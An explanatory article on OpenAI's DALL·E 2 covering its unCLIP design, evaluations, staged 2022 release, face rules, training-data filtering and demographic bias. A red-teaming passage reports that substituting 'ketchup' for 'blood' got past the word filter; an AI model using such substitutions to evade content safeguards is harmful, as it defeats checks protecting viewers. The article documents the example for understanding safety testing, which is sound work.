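# DALL·E 2: OpenAI's staged release of an image generator in 2022, its safety limits and its failures

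## How DALL·E 2 turned text into images

DALL·E 2 was a text-to-image system. A user typed a description, called a prompt, and the system returned pictures to match it. The American company OpenAI announced it in April 2022 and opened it to the public in steps until November of that year. Aditya Ramesh, Prafulla Dhariwal, Alex Nichol, Casey Chu and Mark Chen did the research. OpenAI had already built two such systems. The first DALL·E, from January 2021, used a 12-billion-parameter version of the language model GPT-3, as VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI debuts DALL-E for generating images from text*. GLIDE, from December 2021, used a different method called diffusion, and its network became the core of DALL·E 2. DALL·E 2 is no longer available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company notified developers on 14 November 2025 and removed the system from its API, the interface through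 which other software calls its models, on 12 May 2026. By November 2026, OpenAI had set shutdown dates for all three of the image models it had recommended as replacements.

DALL·E 2 is the name of the whole product, including the filters and rules around the image model. The model's design is called unCLIP, and *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes it in full.

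### CLIP, embeddings and diffusion

unCLIP owes its name to CLIP, a model that OpenAI presented on the same day as the first DALL·E. CLIP draws nothing. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length (1,024 of them in the version behind DALL·E 2). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied them. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs. The training adjusted both encoders so that the embeddings of a true pair pointed in similar directions, while the embeddings of the billion or so mismatched combinations in the batch pointed apart. After enough of this, the closeness of two embeddings is a usable score for how well a caption fits a picture. The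 usual way to compute the score is the dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results.

For DALL·E 2, Ramesh and colleagues trained a larger CLIP on about 650 million images, then kept it fixed while training the other parts on a subset of about 250 million. They left out the rest, which was noisier, because including it had made the generated pictures worse in early tests.

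A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step. To train one, researchers take a real image, mix in random noise of a known strength, and have a network predict the noise. The error is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise they added. To make a new image, the trained model starts with pure noise, subtracts a little of the noise it predicts, and repeats until a picture is left. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) gave such a network a caption as an additional input so that the picture would fit the words.

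### One prompt, step by step

One of the sample prompts in the unCLIP paper is "a teddy bear on a skateboard in times square". CLIP's text encoder first turns these words into a text embedding. A network called the prior then produces a CLIP image embedding, which is roughly the list of numbers that CLIP's image encoder would compute from a photograph of such a bear. The prior is a diffusion model with about a billion parameters, and it removes noise from a list of 1,024 numbers, rather than from pixels, in 64 steps.

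The decoder then turns the image embedding into a picture. It is GLIDE's 3.5-billion-parameter network with extra inputs for the embedding, and it produces a 64×64-pixel image in 250 steps. It also receives the caption through GLIDE's text encoder. Ramesh and colleagues kept this input, hoping it would supply what CLIP fails to capture, such as which adjective belongs to which noun, but it helped little.

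Two more diffusion models enlarge the decoder's 64×64 image, first to 256×256 pixels and then to 1024×1024. Neither receives the caption, because the researchers found no benefit in supplying it. The decoder therefore has to determine what the scene contains using 1/256 as many pixels as the final image. The researchers suspected that this small starting size was why crowded scenes lacked detail, and their examples included a generated photo of Times Square.

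In the notation of probability, the whole procedure is

P(x|y) = P(x|z, y) · P(z|y)

where y is the caption, x a picture and z the CLIP image embedding of that picture. P(x|y) is the probability of each possible picture given the caption, and a text-to-image system has to draw from it. P(z|y) is the probability of each possible embedding given the caption, and this is the prior's job. P(x|z, y) is the probability of each picture once both the embedding and the caption are known, which is the decoder's. Splitting the problem this way loses nothing in principle. CLIP always computes the same z from the same x, so "this picture" and "this picture with its embedding" have the same probability, and the ordinary chain rule does the rest. (The trained networks only approximate these probabilities, of course.)

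The prior learns by minimising a squared error:

L = E ‖f(z⁽ᵗ⁾, t, y) − z‖²

Here z is the embedding of a real training image, z⁽ᵗ⁾ is the same embedding with noise added, t indicates how much noise was added, and f is the network's prediction of the clean embedding. E is the average over many images and noise levels. Most diffusion models predict the noise, but Ramesh and colleagues got better results by predicting the clean embedding directly. When the noise is heavy, many embeddings are still possible, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their average. As the noise is removed, fewer embeddings remain possible. Because the starting noise is random, two runs on the same caption end at different embeddings, perhaps one for a bear seen from the front and one for a bear in the distance.

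unCLIP exploits this with a simple check. It runs the prior twice and keeps whichever embedding has the higher dot product with the caption's text embedding.

The researchers also built a prior that worked more like a language model. It compressed the embedding to 319 numbers, rounded them, and predicted them one after another. The diffusion prior did better in their comparisons and took less computing power to train.

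### Guidance

A diffusion model that merely takes the caption as an input tends to follow it loosely. The remedy is guidance, and it starts in training. For the decoder, Ramesh and colleagues blanked out the CLIP embedding 10% of the time and the caption 50% of the time, so that the same network could predict noise with or without them. At generation time the network makes both predictions, and the system exaggerates the difference:

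guided prediction = prediction without conditions + s × (prediction with conditions − prediction without)

With s = 1, this is the ordinary prediction. With s above 1, each step moves the image further towards whatever distinguishes images that fit the conditions from images in general. Nichol and colleagues found that human judges preferred pictures made this way to pictures steered by CLIP's own matching score. However, raising s also makes the pictures for a given caption more alike.

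### Whether the prior was needed

The system needs a prior because the decoder was trained on CLIP image embeddings, so a text embedding is an unfamiliar kind of input. CLIP's training makes the embeddings of a matching caption and image similar, but not necessarily equal. A caption also fits many pictures. The one about the teddy bear leaves open the weather, the camera angle and the colour of the skateboard, while an image embedding carries at least some of that information.

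Ramesh and colleagues compared three arrangements by their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this measure. Researchers pass a set of real images and a set of generated ones through an image-recognition network called Inception and record the features it extracts. FID is the distance between the two sets of features, based on their averages and spread. A lower score is better, and a set of pictures that are all alike scores badly even if each one looks real.

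A decoder trained on image embeddings had an FID of 16.55 (lower is better) when given text embeddings instead. A decoder trained on text embeddings scored 9.16, and the full system, with both a prior and a decoder, scored 7.99.

The shortcut was clearly worse, but the decoder trained on text embeddings came fairly close to the full system. Human judges preferred the full system 57.0% of the time for photorealism and 53.1% for fit with the caption, each with a margin of error of 3.1 points, so the caption result is barely distinguishable from chance. The models were also small ones trained for the comparison. The case for the prior rests partly on other uses of image embeddings, such as making variations on an existing picture. *Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion* (2025) proposes searching for a suitable embedding by optimisation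 instead of training a prior.

### Against GLIDE and the first DALL·E

GLIDE is the most informative comparison because unCLIP's decoder is GLIDE with the CLIP embedding added. Human evaluators chose between pictures from the two systems, judging which was more photorealistic or which better matched the caption. For diversity, they compared a grid of sixteen pictures from each system, all made from the same caption. They preferred unCLIP 48.9% of the time for photorealism, 45.3% for caption match and 70.5% for diversity, with margins of error of about three points. The two systems were level on realism, GLIDE was slightly better at following the caption, and unCLIP's pictures were far more varied.

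Ramesh and colleagues repeated the comparison at several guidance settings to check whether GLIDE's pictures were less diverse only because its guidance was set too high. At a guidance scale of 2.0, GLIDE came very close to unCLIP on realism and caption match, but its pictures were still less diverse.

This result is slightly odd, because unCLIP's decoder receives everything GLIDE received plus an embedding, and more information would normally leave less room for variety. The researchers' explanation is that a single network in GLIDE determines both the content of the scene and how it is rendered, so guidance affects both. With the prompt "A green vase filled with red roses sitting on top of table", raising GLIDE's guidance made the camera angle, colours and sizes converge. In unCLIP, the prior produces an embedding that sets the main content of the scene before the decoder's guidance is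 applied. When the researchers held the embeddings fixed and raised the decoder's guidance, light and shadow became more realistic and the content stayed the same. Different embeddings therefore still give different scenes, even when the decoder's guidance is strong. It probably also matters that the researchers left the prior unguided in their test of aesthetic quality, after finding that guiding it hurt the results.

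OpenAI's public *DALL·E 2* page compared the new system with the first DALL·E. It reported that evaluators preferred the new system 71.7% of the time for caption matching and 88.8% for photorealism, and that its images had four times the resolution. Most of the gain in evaluators' preferences seems to have come with GLIDE. In Nichol and colleagues' tests a few months earlier, judges had preferred GLIDE to the first DALL·E 69% of the time for caption matching and 87% for photorealism. The two sets of tests may have used different prompts or judges, so the small differences between their results mean little.

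The public used a separate production version of DALL·E 2, so the paper's figures do not describe it exactly. Its models were similar in size to the paper's but had a modified architecture, and OpenAI trained them for longer on a larger dataset filtered for aesthetic quality and safety. OpenAI also made changes to support editing and to keep the model from reproducing its training images.

### Variations and editing

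Besides making pictures from text, DALL·E 2 could produce variations of an existing picture. CLIP's image encoder computes the picture's embedding, and the decoder turns it back into pixels with some fresh randomness. The variations therefore keep what CLIP recorded and differ in the details it discarded. In one example from the paper, variations of a surrealist painting with a clock in it keep the clock and the surrealism while less essential details change. The same method can blend two pictures by decoding embeddings that lie between theirs. It can also alter a picture to fit a phrase, such as by turning a photo of a Victorian house into a photo of a modern one.

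Variations also help show what information CLIP captures from an image. Earlier research had found that CLIP would classify an apple as an iPod if someone put the word "iPod" on it. In the unCLIP paper's example, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%. Yet the decoder drew apples and never an iPod from the same image's embedding, so the embedding must have held much more information about the fruit than the classification suggested. Other decoded pictures revealed gaps, including colours swapped between objects and garbled lettering. *un²CLIP* (2025) later used an unCLIP decoder to improve how well CLIP captures visual detail.

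DALL·E 2's ability to edit part of a picture, known as inpainting, comes from GLIDE. Nichol and colleagues erased random regions of training images and had the network fill them in, given the caption, the rest of the image and a mask marking the gap. A user could then erase part of a photograph, type what should be there, and get a result that matched the surrounding style and lighting. BigDATAwire (2022) described the same ability in DALL·E 2, including matching the original's shadows and textures. Nichol and colleagues had warned in 2021 that a system this capable would make convincing disinformation and deepfakes much easier to produce, so they released only a smaller model trained on filtered data.

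## Red-teaming, the waitlist and the rules on faces

OpenAI let outsiders use DALL·E 2 at full size, which it had not done with GLIDE. It kept the model on its own servers and chose who could send prompts, so it could refuse a prompt, close an account or change a rule at any time. Between April and November 2022, the number of users grew from a few hundred to more than three million, and OpenAI changed its rules on human faces twice.

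### The red team and the system card

In February 2022, about two months before the announcement, OpenAI brought in 23 outside researchers as a red team, a group that looks for harmful or faulty behaviour before a release. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), one of the team's main suggestions was to start with trusted users only, and OpenAI followed it. Some members also advised releasing the system without the ability to make faces. OpenAI kept that ability but restricted what users could do with the results.

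OpenAI released DALL·E 2 more cautiously than GPT-3, which vetted developers and companies could use commercially while scholars were still testing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team had told Vox in 2021 that this order should "maybe" change for future models.

Sources differ on the size of the first group, probably because they count different people. Vox gave about 400, including OpenAI's employees and board members as well as academics and creative professionals the company picked. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) gives 200 "artists, researchers, and trusted users", which seems to leave out the staff.

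OpenAI also published a system card, "Risks and Limitations", which describes the system's risks and safeguards. It sorts the risks into explicit content, bias, harassment, disinformation, economic effects, and copyright and trademarks. One example under explicit content shows a weakness in filtering by word. The system refused to draw a man with blood all over his shirt but accepted the same request with "ketchup" in place of "blood", though most viewers would take the result for blood.

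Concerns about harassment and disinformation centered largely on image editing, which took much less time and skill in DALL·E 2 than in Photoshop. The economic risk was that the system would replace some work by designers, photographers, models and artists. It could also draw trademarked logos and copyrighted characters.

OpenAI acknowledged one risk that the preview posed even if nobody misused it. In a passage that Vox quoted, the company wrote that showing what the technology could do "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics".

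### Who could use it, and what they could do with faces

During the research preview, from April to July 2022, users could not use the images they generated commercially. The content policy banned violent, adult and political images, among others. Filters checked prompts and uploaded images, and OpenAI used automated systems and people to watch for misuse. Smithsonian Magazine also described a ban on asking for recognisable people by name and a watermark identifying the pictures as AI-generated, which a user could potentially crop out.

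| Date in 2022 | Access | Realistic faces | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Research preview for a few hundred people | Users may generate them but not share them | No |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people a week from the waitlist | Same | No |
| 21 June | Same | Users may share invented faces; OpenAI blocks uploads of real faces and likenesses of public figures | No |
| 20 July | Beta: 1 million invitations, paid credits | Same | Yes, including pictures from the preview |
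| 19 September | Same | Users may upload and edit real faces with consent | Yes |
| Late September | Anyone can sign up | Same | Yes |
| 3 November | Developers can build DALL·E 2 into their own products | No change announced | Yes |

(OpenAI's own timeline, in its post on the end of the waitlist, puts the preview in March and the beta in June, a month earlier than its announcements at the time.)

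The original rule let users generate realistic faces but not share them. One early tester removed a picture from the blog post *Playing with DALL·E 2* for this reason. The same tester found the system's people much less convincing than its animals and wondered whether OpenAI had done this deliberately, perhaps by removing most pictures of people from the training data. If it had, the effect was limited, since in June another tester, Patrick Clair, called the system "actually excellent at faces".

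In May, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) gave bias as the reason for the rule. OpenAI had asked early users not to share realistic faces while it worked on the biases DALL·E 2 had inherited from its training data. The company believed the rule had been effective in limiting harm and said it would continue.

On 21 June 2022, OpenAI began allowing users to share realistic faces of people who did not exist. In an email to testers quoted by Vice, it credited the change to "two new safety measures" against deceptive content. The system now rejected attempts to create the likeness of any public figure, not just political figures as before, and it stopped users from uploading human faces to generate similar ones.

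Neither measure addressed bias, the problem OpenAI had named in May. The company announced its technique for making generated people more diverse in July, so for about a month users could share faces while that problem was, going by its public statements, still unsolved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) traced the original restriction to fear of fraud with fake pictures of celebrities and politicians. OpenAI may have worried about both bias and fraud from the start, in which case its explanation in May was incomplete.

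The new safeguards also left a gap. The Decoder pointed out that a picture of invented children in a war zone can still mislead people. OpenAI's guidelines probably prohibited such a picture as deception, but a block on celebrities would not catch it.

Some users told OpenAI that blocking face uploads had also prevented legitimate uses. A reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL·E 2 to help patients visualise results, filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them, and others missed trying out hairstyles on themselves. Gizmodo (2022) quoted these examples from the email in which OpenAI announced the return of face uploads on 19 September. The company said more robust filters and new ways of detecting misuse had made the change possible. Users now needed the consent of the person in the picture and the legal rights to the image. A photograph does not show whether its subject consented,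 so the rule must have relied heavily on users' honesty.

### From preview to product

OpenAI began charging for DALL·E 2 with the July beta. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), users got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 each month after, and could buy 115 more for $15. One credit bought four pictures from a prompt, or three from an edit or variation, so a picture from a prompt cost a little over three cents. Users also gained the right to reprint, sell and merchandise what they made. Some had already told OpenAI about plans for children's books, game characters and film storyboards.

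More than 1.5 million people were using DALL·E 2 when the waitlist ended. By 3 November, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022), over 3 million people were using it to make more than 4 million images a day. Microsoft was adding it to its Designer app and Bing search engine. The API included OpenAI's filters for content such as gore and hate symbols, so developers did not have to build all the moderation themselves.

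### What the May figures can show

When OpenAI began admitting people from the waitlist in May, users had made over 3 million images. Jang reported that OpenAI had flagged less than 0.05% of the downloaded or publicly shared images as potential violations of its content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of these, and the company deactivated the accounts. The confirmed share was therefore below

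0.0005 × 0.30 = 0.00015

or about 1.5 in every 10,000 downloaded or shared images. The Decoder applied this rate to all 3 million images and arrived at about 450 violations. However, OpenAI's percentage covers only the images that users downloaded or shared, and it did not publish their number. The figure of 450 is better read as a ceiling on the confirmed cases among them.

The rate is low, but it covers only violations that OpenAI caught in images that users downloaded or shared. OpenAI had also picked these users, and they knew it could take away their access, so they probably behaved better than a million strangers would. Even if the rate had held until November, 4 million images a day would have meant up to 600 confirmed violations a day, assuming that users downloaded or shared every image.

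Reviewers left about 70% of the flags unconfirmed, which suggests that the system often flagged harmless pictures. In September, OpenAI was still working to reduce "false flags".

### Learning from users, and the race with rivals

Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, argued that letting a limited group use a model shows researchers which issues will come up in the real world. "There's a lot you can't predict," he told Vox. The surgeon's later use of the system gives him some support, since a company is unlikely to think of such a use by itself. Jang was still writing in 2025 that after every launch OpenAI discovers uses it had never imagined.

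Vox objected that many of the problems were already known, since OpenAI had documented the system's biases itself. Some experts wanted companies to hold back new models until research on AI ethics had caught up. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, said the field did not even have standard measures of bias. Without them, it is hard to tell when a preview has taught a company enough to let more people in. Jang's post tied faster growth to OpenAI's "confidence" in its safety system but gave no threshold.

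Brundage's argument works best for problems nobody has foreseen. For a known problem such as bias, OpenAI needed a different defence, presumably that a small, non-commercial preview would do little harm while it looked for a fix. That defence weakened as the number of users grew.

Competition also played a part in the timing. Brundage said that some of OpenAI's researchers were excited to get the system out because they saw "that others were catching up". This makes it hard to believe that safety alone set the date, though it does not prove that rivals did. Vox saw a wider problem of incentives and cited two remedies from a paper by Anthropic, another AI company. One was to give academics cheap access to computing power, because they have less reason to rush a model to market. The other was regulation, starting with voluntary good practice that governments could later write into law.

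### Stable Diffusion

On 22 August 2022, Stability AI released a rival image generator, Stable Diffusion, to the public. Like DALL·E 2, it was a diffusion model, but Stability AI "released the whole thing", as Willison (2022) emphasised. Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could download it and run it at home. The licence allowed commercial use but barred users from breaking the law, generating false information or discriminating against people.

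Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* made ethical and legal use the user's responsibility. The software came with a classifier that removed some kinds of output by default, and users could "readily" adjust it. Earlier that month, Stability AI had run a restricted stage of its own, giving the code to just over a thousand researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that even at that stage the model lacked DALL·E 2's filters on public figures. The model leaked onto the message board 4chan, and people used it to make fake nude pictures of celebrities, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022).

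OpenAI's filters, monitoring and account closures worked because OpenAI ran the model. Someone running a downloaded model has no account to lose, and nobody reviews their prompts. After August 2022 OpenAI could still control what its own service produced, which probably continued to stop casual misuse, but it could no longer keep the capability away from people determined to abuse it.

Stability AI (2023) defended open release to the US Congress by arguing that developers can freely use, integrate and adapt the model. That freedom has also helped people make sexual images of others without their consent. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes on Demand* examines thousands of downloadable models, including variants of Stable Diffusion, on the sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai. Women were the targets of 96% of the models made for deepfakes of particular people, and these models took little time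 and few resources to make.

It is hard to say whether the DALL·E 2 preview spurred OpenAI's rivals on, as the company had feared in the system card. Google presented its Imagen generator in May 2022 and Meta its Make-A-Scene in July, so soon after the preview that both were probably well advanced before it. It is also unclear whether rivals influenced OpenAI. The company restored face uploads exactly four weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release and dropped the waitlist soon afterwards, attributing both steps to better safeguards. Given what Brundage had said in the spring, it is reasonable to suspect that competition mattered too, but the dates alone are not enough to tell.

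### The rules on real people since 2022

OpenAI tried to block all images of public figures throughout the DALL·E series. It dropped this policy in March 2025 with GPT-4o's built-in image generator. Under OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), users could generate images of adult public figures, subject to limits that included restrictions on erotic, hateful and violent content. Public figures who objected could opt out. The company wanted to allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

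By then Jang led OpenAI's work on model behaviour. Her *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) described a move from "blanket refusals" to preventing real-world harm, and argued that OpenAI should not decide who was important enough to protect. An opt-out shifts the work to the people depicted, who have to learn that it exists before they can use it. The rules for photographs remained stricter. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) required explicit consent to edit an image of any real person. A user could therefore request a picture of a politician by name without permission, but needed the politician's consent to edit a photograph of them.

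OpenAI has also reused its 2022 methods when it thought the risks called for them. In 2025 it launched its video generator Sora 2 through limited invitations and restricted uploads showing photorealistic people.

The general rule in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, is that users may not use someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This seems to allow an obvious caricature but not a convincing fake.

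OpenAI issued two system cards for image generators in 2026, the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) in September. Both cards treat political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people as violations. The safeguards check the request, any uploaded image and the finished picture. Both models also attach metadata about a picture's origin and an invisible watermark, which is harder to remove than one a user can crop out.

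The tests in these cards cover images that the filters would have let through, which the figures from May 2022 left out. For Images 2.0 in its standard mode, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automated grader judged all of them. It found 685 violations. The filters caught 658 of these and missed 27, or 0.9% of all the images. Unlike the 2022 figures, these results do not indicate how often ordinary users break the rules.

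OpenAI reported results for Images 2.5 by category. One category combines "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious figures and attempts to get around the safeguards. In that category, 1.64% of test prompts produced a violating image that the safeguards missed, compared with 2.08% for Images 2.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither card contains a separate rule for public figures or mentions the 2025 opt-out.

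## Training-data filters, demographic bias and the words added to prompts

OpenAI filtered prompts and closed accounts to limit what people could do with DALL·E 2. It had also removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data to limit what the model could draw. As a side effect, models trained on the filtered data drew fewer women. OpenAI corrected for that during training, but plenty of bias remained, and in July 2022 the company began changing users' prompts without saying so.

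### Filtering the training images

The training set contained hundreds of millions of images, too many for people to check. In a post on "pre-training mitigations", OpenAI described how it built classifiers to find the violent and sexual ones, using a method it had developed for GLIDE. For each category, staff wrote a specification and collected a few hundred examples, some that fitted it and some that did not. A classifier trained on so few examples makes many mistakes, so OpenAI improved it through rounds of human labelling.

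In some rounds, OpenAI worked on reducing false alarms. It set the classifier to flag nearly everything that might be harmful, and people labelled the flagged images. Most were harmless, so the labellers saw fairly few disturbing ones. But this method could not find harmful images that the classifier was missing. To find those, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which harmful images they tended to pass as safe. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar-looking images and had people label them.

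For the final run, OpenAI preferred losing good images to keeping bad ones. It reasoned that it could teach a model more later, but that making a model forget something is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of what they removed broke no rule. To check the filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The version trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit material when asked for it.

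OpenAI also wanted to stop the model from copying its training images. Its earlier models had occasionally done so, mostly with simple graphics that had many near-duplicates in the data. The company therefore removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset. A search using 50,000 prompts found a few hundred copies before the removal and none after it.

### How filtering worsened gender bias

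For the prompt "a ceo", the GLIDE model trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women, while the one trained on filtered data drew almost only men.

OpenAI suspected two causes. The internet pictures may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers themselves may also have been biased, despite efforts to prevent it.

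OpenAI measured the effect by comparing how often words appeared in the captions before and after filtering. The filters had processed only the images, but each image had a caption, so the captions gave a rough record of what had been removed. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

If the two words had been equally common at the start, these cuts would leave "woman" with about 48% of the mentions (86 out of 180). That is a small shift compared with the near-disappearance of female chief executives. The filters may have removed a much larger share of some kinds of picture than the overall count suggests, or the model may have exaggerated the imbalance in its data.

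OpenAI explained its remedy with an example about cats and dogs. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of each, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Cats now outnumber dogs two to one, and a model trained on the remaining pictures will probably draw more cats. Counting errors on dog pictures double during training is like showing the model each of those pictures twice, which restores the balance.

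Real images do not come sorted into cats and dogs, so OpenAI trained another classifier to work out the weights. It drew images equally from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and had the classifier predict which dataset each came from. The weight of an image was then

w = P(unfiltered|image) / P(filtered|image)

where P(unfiltered|image) is the estimated probability that the image came from the unfiltered data, and P(filtered|image) is the probability that it came from the filtered data. If the first is 0.8, the second is 0.2 and the weight is 4. Such an image is four times as likely to turn up in the unfiltered data, so it should count four times. In the example above, an ideal classifier would give dogs a probability of 0.6 and cats about 0.43. The weights would be 1.5 and 0.75, and a dog would again count twice as much as a cat.

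OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak, training only a linear layer on top of a small CLIP model. A more powerful one might have learned exactly which images the filters removed and given every remaining image the same weight, so the reweighting would have changed nothing. A weak classifier detects only the broad kinds of image that the filters made rarer, which is what the correction needs.

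The method worked well by OpenAI's own measure. With the weights applied, one of the two words was 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data and the other 1% more frequent, which cut the gap between them from eight percentage points to two. When OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights, its pictures became much more like the unfiltered model's for the prompts where bias had appeared.

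Even the model trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women for "a ceo". Reweighting undid only the bias that the filters had added, and OpenAI claimed no more than that. The company called fixing bias in the original data "a difficult sociotechnical task" that it was still studying.

### The bias that remained

OpenAI's April 2022 system card illustrated gender and racial bias with DALL·E 2's pictures of lawyers and flight attendants. One red-team member reported that eight out of eight attempts with negative prompts had returned men of colour. The sample is small, but even if half of the men DALL·E 2 drew had been men of colour, the chance of getting eight in a row would have been 1 in 256.

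OpenAI's Miles Brundage told Vox that nobody in the industry had "a great, foolproof answer" to bias. He said much of the work was "just being transparent and upfront with users about the remaining limitations".

### The July 2022 change

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". OpenAI applied it "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". To design and evaluate the technique, the company used biased pictures that early users had flagged, as Jang had asked them to in May. When it opened the paid beta two days later, it listed the technique among its safety improvements.

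OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds once the technique was in place. It did not give the rates before and after. If the ratio compares percentages, the earlier one was at most about 8%, since 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%. The later one could be anywhere from very low to nearly 100%.

Users soon worked out what the technique probably was. Richard Zhang tried the prompt "pixel art of a person holding a text sign that says", leaving out the sign's text. Andy Baio did much the same with "a sign that spells" on the day of the announcement, according to *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022). Some of the pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "black", "female", "woman" and "Asian".

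An added word would be very hard to detect in an ordinary request. If a user types "a photo of a teacher" and the system adds "Black", the result is a Black teacher, which the model might have drawn anyway. The unfinished prompt "a text sign that says" removes this ambiguity because it stops where the wording of the sign should come. If the system adds "black" at the end, the model writes that word on the sign.

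The evidence is indirect but good. Training photos of people with signs, at protests for instance, might also include some of these words, but that would not explain the pixel art well. The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* noted that the words appeared only occasionally, which fits a system that adds them at random. Baio's prompt, as Offert and Phan give it, did not mention a person, so OpenAI may have applied the technique more widely than its description suggested.

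OpenAI's two July posts confirmed that the technique existed and roughly when it applied. They did not mention adding words.

### Changing the prompt instead of the model

Offert and Phan argued that OpenAI had found a way to "fix" the user and left the model alone. This seems right as a description of the mechanism. An added word changes the caption, so the prior produces a different image embedding and the decoder generates a different person. The trained networks stay the same, so any prompt that does not trigger the technique still produces the old defaults.

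Offert and Phan also made a larger political claim that the model, in drawing mostly white people, was accurately reproducing the whiteness that has dominated Western visual culture, not making a statistical error. On this view, hidden keywords conceal the problem. They also thought OpenAI's approach was "primarily self-serving", as it coincided with the launch of the commercial product. The timing is consistent with that charge, but a company about to admit a million people would also have had good reason to reduce bias first. Offert and Phan accepted that users would have seen a real improvement in the pictures.

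Casey Fiesler, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, defended the technique on those grounds, while calling it "a band-aid". She told The Daily Beast that the bias was still inside DALL·E, but that people see only the output, and she preferred the technique to "just getting results of white men". She asked those who thought AI should reflect reality, "what's wrong with reflecting a better world than what we have?" She compared the issue to representation in film and other media, where people care whether they see anyone like themselves.

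OpenAI could also introduce, adjust or withdraw the technique without any retraining, whereas rebalancing hundreds of millions of images would have meant training a new model.

The secrecy is harder to defend. In the spring Brundage had described openness with users as a large part of OpenAI's work on bias, but by July the company was apparently rewriting their requests without telling them. Someone who wanted a blank sign and got one reading "female" had no way of knowing why. Even a sentence in the interface would have helped, and it would have let users turn down unwanted changes. The secrecy also made DALL·E 2 harder for outside researchers to study, because they could not be sure which prompt the model had received.

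### What outside researchers found

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues compared DALL·E 2 with two versions of Stable Diffusion. They prompted all three models for a "photo portrait" of someone in each of 146 professions from US labour statistics.

They first had a captioning model describe the pictures. Of the captions that mentioned a gender, 20% mentioned a woman for DALL·E 2, compared with 38% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 33% for Stable Diffusion 2. Women make up an average of 47% of the workers in these professions. A second model, which answered a question about each person's appearance, gave similar results.

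Captioning models are biased, and an invented person has no actual gender or ethnicity for them to identify. The researchers therefore added a method that did not require labelling anyone. They generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named various genders and ethnicities, then sorted these into 24 clusters by visual similarity. They then checked which clusters the pictures of each profession fell into. The table gives the share that fell into clusters associated with the word "woman".

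| Professions, by share of women | Women in the US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

The results for race were also poor. In the professions with the most Black workers, where they made up 22.1% of the workforce, 4.5% of DALL·E 2's pictures fell into clusters associated with the word "Black", compared with 16.8% and 16.1% for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. DALL·E 2's share hardly varied between groups of professions.

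The comparison with the workforce is rough because a cluster associated with "woman" is not quite the same as a set of pictures of women. Comparing the three systems with each other is more reliable, since all went through the same procedure, and DALL·E 2 did worst in every row.

This is surprising, because the project began in early 2023, months after OpenAI's fix, and "Photo portrait of a firefighter" is the kind of prompt that OpenAI said the technique covered. But Luccioni and colleagues could use DALL·E 2 only through OpenAI's API and couldn't check whether anything was altering their prompts. OpenAI may have applied the technique only in its own app, or it may have applied it in the API too, with little effect on these prompts. The study is good evidence of what the researchers received from DALL·E 2 in 2023, but not of whether the added words worked.

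Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023), in *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked at stereotypes beyond the race and gender of the person pictured. They mostly measured Stable Diffusion. For DALL·E they gave examples rather than rates, and concluded that it performed similarly to Stable Diffusion despite OpenAI's safeguards. "An African man standing next to a house" produced a more run-down house than the same prompt with "American". "Happy family" produced stereotypically heterosexual couples with children.

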